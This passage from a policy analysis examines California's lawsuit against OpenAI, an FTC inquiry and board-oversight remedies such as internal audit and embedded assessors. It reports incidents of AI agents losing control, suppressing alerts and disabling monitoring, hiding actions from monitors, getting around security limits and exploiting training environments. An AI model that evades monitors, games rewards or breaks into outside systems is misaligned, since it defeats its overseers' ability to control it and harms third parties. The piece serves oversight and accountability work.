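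The claim about misleading statements may be the most important for public disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. Yet OpenAI has acknowledged, in a passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI might reply that it never promised to run them there, since its monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents. The outcome of the claim may depend on the exact wording of OpenAI's promises. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a statement likely to deceive the public can be fraudulent even if the company believed it, so the state doesn't have to prove what any director knew.

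Bonta also reveals that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public had heard of at most nine such incidents, counting all six September cases as losses of control and adding Hugging Face, the German wiki and a break-in at RubyGems, a software library. However, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Nobody outside the company can tell without a list, and it is not known whether the SSC has seen one.

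Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta's description is accurate, he could not find out what had happened even though he had negotiated the nonprofit's safety powers and met regularly with the company.

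Bonta is suing the nonprofit, but his allegations about oversight are not very specific. In the introduction to the complaint, he refers to the nonprofit and the company together as "OpenAI". When he writes that tests took place "without proper oversight", he seems to mean supervision of the tests themselves. He does not mention the SSC there or allege that a director received a warning. Neither of his two claims is for breach of the 2025 memorandum. Suing the nonprofit could still matter a great deal, because the state can demand documents from it as a party, perhaps including the SSC's minutes, and a judge could order it to supervise the company differently.

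OpenAI's main reply, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, is that the suit seems to single it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Other labs do have the problem, and Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But sharing a technical problem with other labs does not excuse a company for misleading people about how well it controls it.

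OpenAI can make a better argument from its recent openness. Bonta uses some of the company's own publications against it, including, the Associated Press reports, its disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If admissions like this one become the basis of lawsuits, other developers may decide to admit less. A court could reduce that risk by penalizing false assurances more heavily than honest reports of failure.

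The state is seeking court orders, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $200,000 per defendant. They could be far larger if a judge counted each customer OpenAI allegedly misled as a separate violation. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

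### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI developers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed the inquiry on September 30 and that the companies include OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

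The FTC's investigation covers more than one company, so the agency could ask each the same questions about when staff noticed an incident, when directors heard and why publication took so long. The answers would allow a much fairer comparison of boards than the dates now available. But the agency normally keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without publishing its findings.

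## Can auditors and outside assessors keep a board informed?

Directors are supposed to learn of problems earlier than regulators, who usually step in after something has gone wrong. But directors who hear only from managers cannot tell when the managers are mistaken or have left something out. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company's leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can delay a launch, but it gets much of its information from people who want the release to go ahead.

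A board can get a second source of information by setting up an internal audit team, hiring its own staff and lawyers, or admitting outside assessors.

### An internal audit team

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a system that most listed companies use. At an AI developer, the people who build a model would be responsible for managing its risks, and a safety or compliance team would advise and challenge them. Separate internal auditors would check whether the whole system works and report to the directors, usually through the board's audit committee.

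The board would then hear from two sides. A chief risk officer might report that a new model is below the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The head of internal audit might add that the test was too easy to show much. Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests can mislead its board, and suggests what auditors could do about each:

- The developer may never have tested for a particular danger. Auditors can examine how it chooses its tests and find out what other companies test for.
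- A model may behave differently in real use. Auditors can check how well early test results predict later ones.
- The people who test a model are often the people who built it. Auditors can sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations.
- Most tests record what a model does but not why, so a deceptive model might pass. Auditors with enough technical skill can test for deception themselves.

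Auditors could also check whether a company keeps the promises in its safety framework. A pause costs so much that everyone involved has a reason to decide the safeguards are good enough, so Schuett wants auditors to attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. Worried employees could also confide in them. Auditors don't answer to management but still work for the company, so an employee could show them secret material without leaking it.

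Audits take time, however. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors could have added weeks or months to that. Senior managers also tend to find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers who should do the audits, weighing independence against the protection of secrets, and how often to do them without disrupting the company too much.

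Schuett found no public sign that the leading AI developers had an internal audit team, though Microsoft has since made its safety framework subject to internal audit. Companies that go public must have an internal audit function if they list on the New York Stock Exchange, but not if they list on Nasdaq, as Anthropic did.

### Staff and lawyers who work only for the board

Internal auditors usually follow a plan set months ahead, but a director who has just read a puzzling incident report needs someone who can look into it that week.

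A safety committee could hire a few engineers and give them access to test results, security alerts and the records of internal safety groups. The engineers would read the original documents, talk to the people who wrote them, and tell the directors what management's summary left out. The committee would have to control their pay and have the sole power to dismiss them, or they would face the same pressure as other employees. The SSC has no visible staff of this kind.

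Directors may also need their own lawyer. A company's lawyers represent the company but take most of their instructions from managers, and they often advise on whether an incident has to be reported. A lawyer hired by the directors could give a second opinion or investigate an executive. US securities law lets the audit committees of listed companies hire independent lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. A safety committee has no such right unless the company grants it. OpenAI's directors hired WilmerHale in 2023, but only for one investigation, after the crisis was over.

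This remedy is cheap and quick to set up. Its main danger is that managers may write less down if they expect the board's staff to read everything. It also does little for the public, because the staff and lawyers would owe the board confidentiality.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Outside groups have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The GPT-5 tests covered abilities including hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. But GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that the risks also depend on how developers use and control models internally, which outsiders cannot see through external testing. The Hugging Face attack began with models that OpenAI was still training and testing internally.

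Afterward, OpenAI asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to review what its agents had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers first spent two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these AI agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

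METR and Redwood were open about these problems, and their findings are still useful. A reader can probably trust a count of the messages more than an AI agent's explanation of why other agents sent them. The narrow scope was a bigger limitation. The review covered events from July 7, so it could not establish why staff had let a hacking test continue on June 27, or whether anyone had warned a director. It is unconfirmed whether the SSC had a say in the scope, whether the reviewers briefed it, or whether OpenAI could remove anything from their published findings.

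METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a separate test of its monitoring system, from July 21 to August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

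OpenAI received a 61-page report on this test. A broad summary became public on October 22, about ten weeks after the work ended, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. Whether the SSC saw the full report is unconfirmed.

### The four assessors of November 2026

On September 12, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce evaluate AI models. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

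The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms that thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes from OpenAI and the assessors.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and staff | Publication | Do findings go to the SSC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Four months, six people | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | Unconfirmed |
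| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Unconfirmed | Some findings, as the work progresses | Unconfirmed |
| METR | Unintended behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only; OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information | Yes, in full |

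Apollo's project is far larger than the Hugging Face review. Six people working for four months amount to about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 days on site for the three reviewers in the summer.

Transluce has the clearest route to the board. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the dispute with its contact at the company, and can then go to executives and the SSC. It can also approach the SSC directly. The SSC will get Transluce's complete findings, including results on at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may not publish those results, so the directors could learn of a serious danger in an unreleased model, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, without the public finding out.

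Apollo is better protected against having its findings suppressed. OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions weaken its evidence. Transluce can likewise report which access requests OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions. OpenAI has the final decision on access, but refusing it exposes the company to public criticism.

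The rules on talking to employees are much tighter. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to meet other employees. But someone who wants to warn Apollo about a manager would first have to let the company know, and few people are likely to try after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

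Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor can study a model's behavior without them, but would struggle to find out who knew about a problem or whether managers had ignored a team's warning.

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's project is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalls that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. In their October letter to the SSC, Korbak and the other two researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

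OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, but these are short first projects, and the company told NPR that it expects to deepen them. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. That information would be especially useful to the SSC because it concerns what managers do with the evidence before the committee sees it.

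### Anthropic's promise and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman responded by promising the same. It is unconfirmed which evaluators Anthropic has since admitted under the pledge, on what terms, or whether they will report to its board's safety and risk committee or to its trust. OpenAI has publicly fallen short of its promise, and critics can examine its terms. Without those details from Anthropic, nobody can yet judge whether it is doing better.

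On September 29, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools do not break into other systems. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

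The committee could be new at Meta and at xAI's parent, SpaceX, where no board-level AI safety committee is confirmed. The auditor's value depends on who hires it and who reads its report first, neither of which is confirmed. An auditor that reports to the board committee would work much like the internal audit team Schuett describes, but with more independence. If it reports to the chief executive instead, the directors would be no better informed than before.

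The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot sue a company just for ignoring it. But a company that falsely told customers or investors it was complying could face a claim for misleading them. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, has helped fund a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Some safety advocates therefore doubt that he wants binding requirements. OpenAI describes the donation as personal.

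ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Thezvi points out that the company did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of access like an employee's, and suspects it of moving to an easier standard. The accord requires independent assessment, which the November projects arguably provide.

State law could make audits compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit. It is unconfirmed whether newer audit legislation in California and Illinois would send an auditor's findings to the directors.

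### Can a company choose its own examiners?

OpenAI selected the four organizations, and it must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say on so much of it. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets out what more than 100 researchers and others consider necessary. Evaluators should control what they write, have no other significant business with the developer, and never accept payment that depends on their findings.

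Transluce meets the condition on payment easily, since it takes no money from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire is a harder case because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's rules provide for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which usually delay a move to a job that could create a conflict.

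Even an unpaid assessor may want to be invited back. Transluce hopes for deeper access next year, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. The SSC could reduce this pressure by choosing the assessors itself and promising them a fixed term, much as audit committees choose the accountants who check a listed company's finances. Approval of individual staff would then cover only security checks.

Developers also worry that assessors could carry secrets to rivals. The concern is reasonable, but METR and Redwood's summer arrangement shows that a company can grant deep access while keeping its devices on the premises. GovAI argues that having assessors work inside a company allows stronger security than sending sensitive material out. The need for secrecy also does not justify keeping findings from directors.

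It is harder to prevent companies from complying in form only. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect companies more than people. OpenAI could truthfully announce four independent assessments even though, as thezvi notes, none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. GovAI recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommends that the assessments cover how internal agents are monitored, those agents' security controls and permissions, and whether models behave as intended. OpenAI's November projects focus mainly on models' behavior, and a broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on an agreement about scope.

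### Which past failures would these remedies have caught?

The table matches earlier failures at OpenAI with the remedies that seem most likely to have helped. Some of the failures are only alleged, and the choices of remedy are speculative.

| Failure | Most useful remedy | What it could have done | Why it might not have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman reportedly misstated which GPT-4 additions had safety approval | Board staff | Compared his account with the joint safety board's records | Someone still had to think of checking |
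| Executives reportedly dismissed two employees' warnings about monitoring | Internal audit | Taken the warnings to directors | The employees had to know and trust the auditors |
| The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the tests behind the Hugging Face attack | Internal audit | Compared a list of where agents ran with a list of where monitors ran | The auditors might have overlooked research systems |
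| Training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment | Embedded assessors | Found the pattern in training records | OpenAI chooses which records they see |
| OpenAI kept quiet about its agents' use of a German wiki | The board's own lawyer | Given directors a second opinion on disclosure | The directors had to hear about the incident first |
| OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers without a public explanation of what they had shared | The board's own lawyer | Reviewed the file and told staff whether the company had followed its rules | Privacy could have kept the explanation vague |

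The table omits the June 27 decision to let the hacking test continue because no auditor or assessor works fast enough to overrule staff responding to an alert. A clear rule about when to stop a test would have been more useful that day. But the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later, and that might have been enough time for someone working for the board to read the alert, ask why the test was still running, and tell a director.
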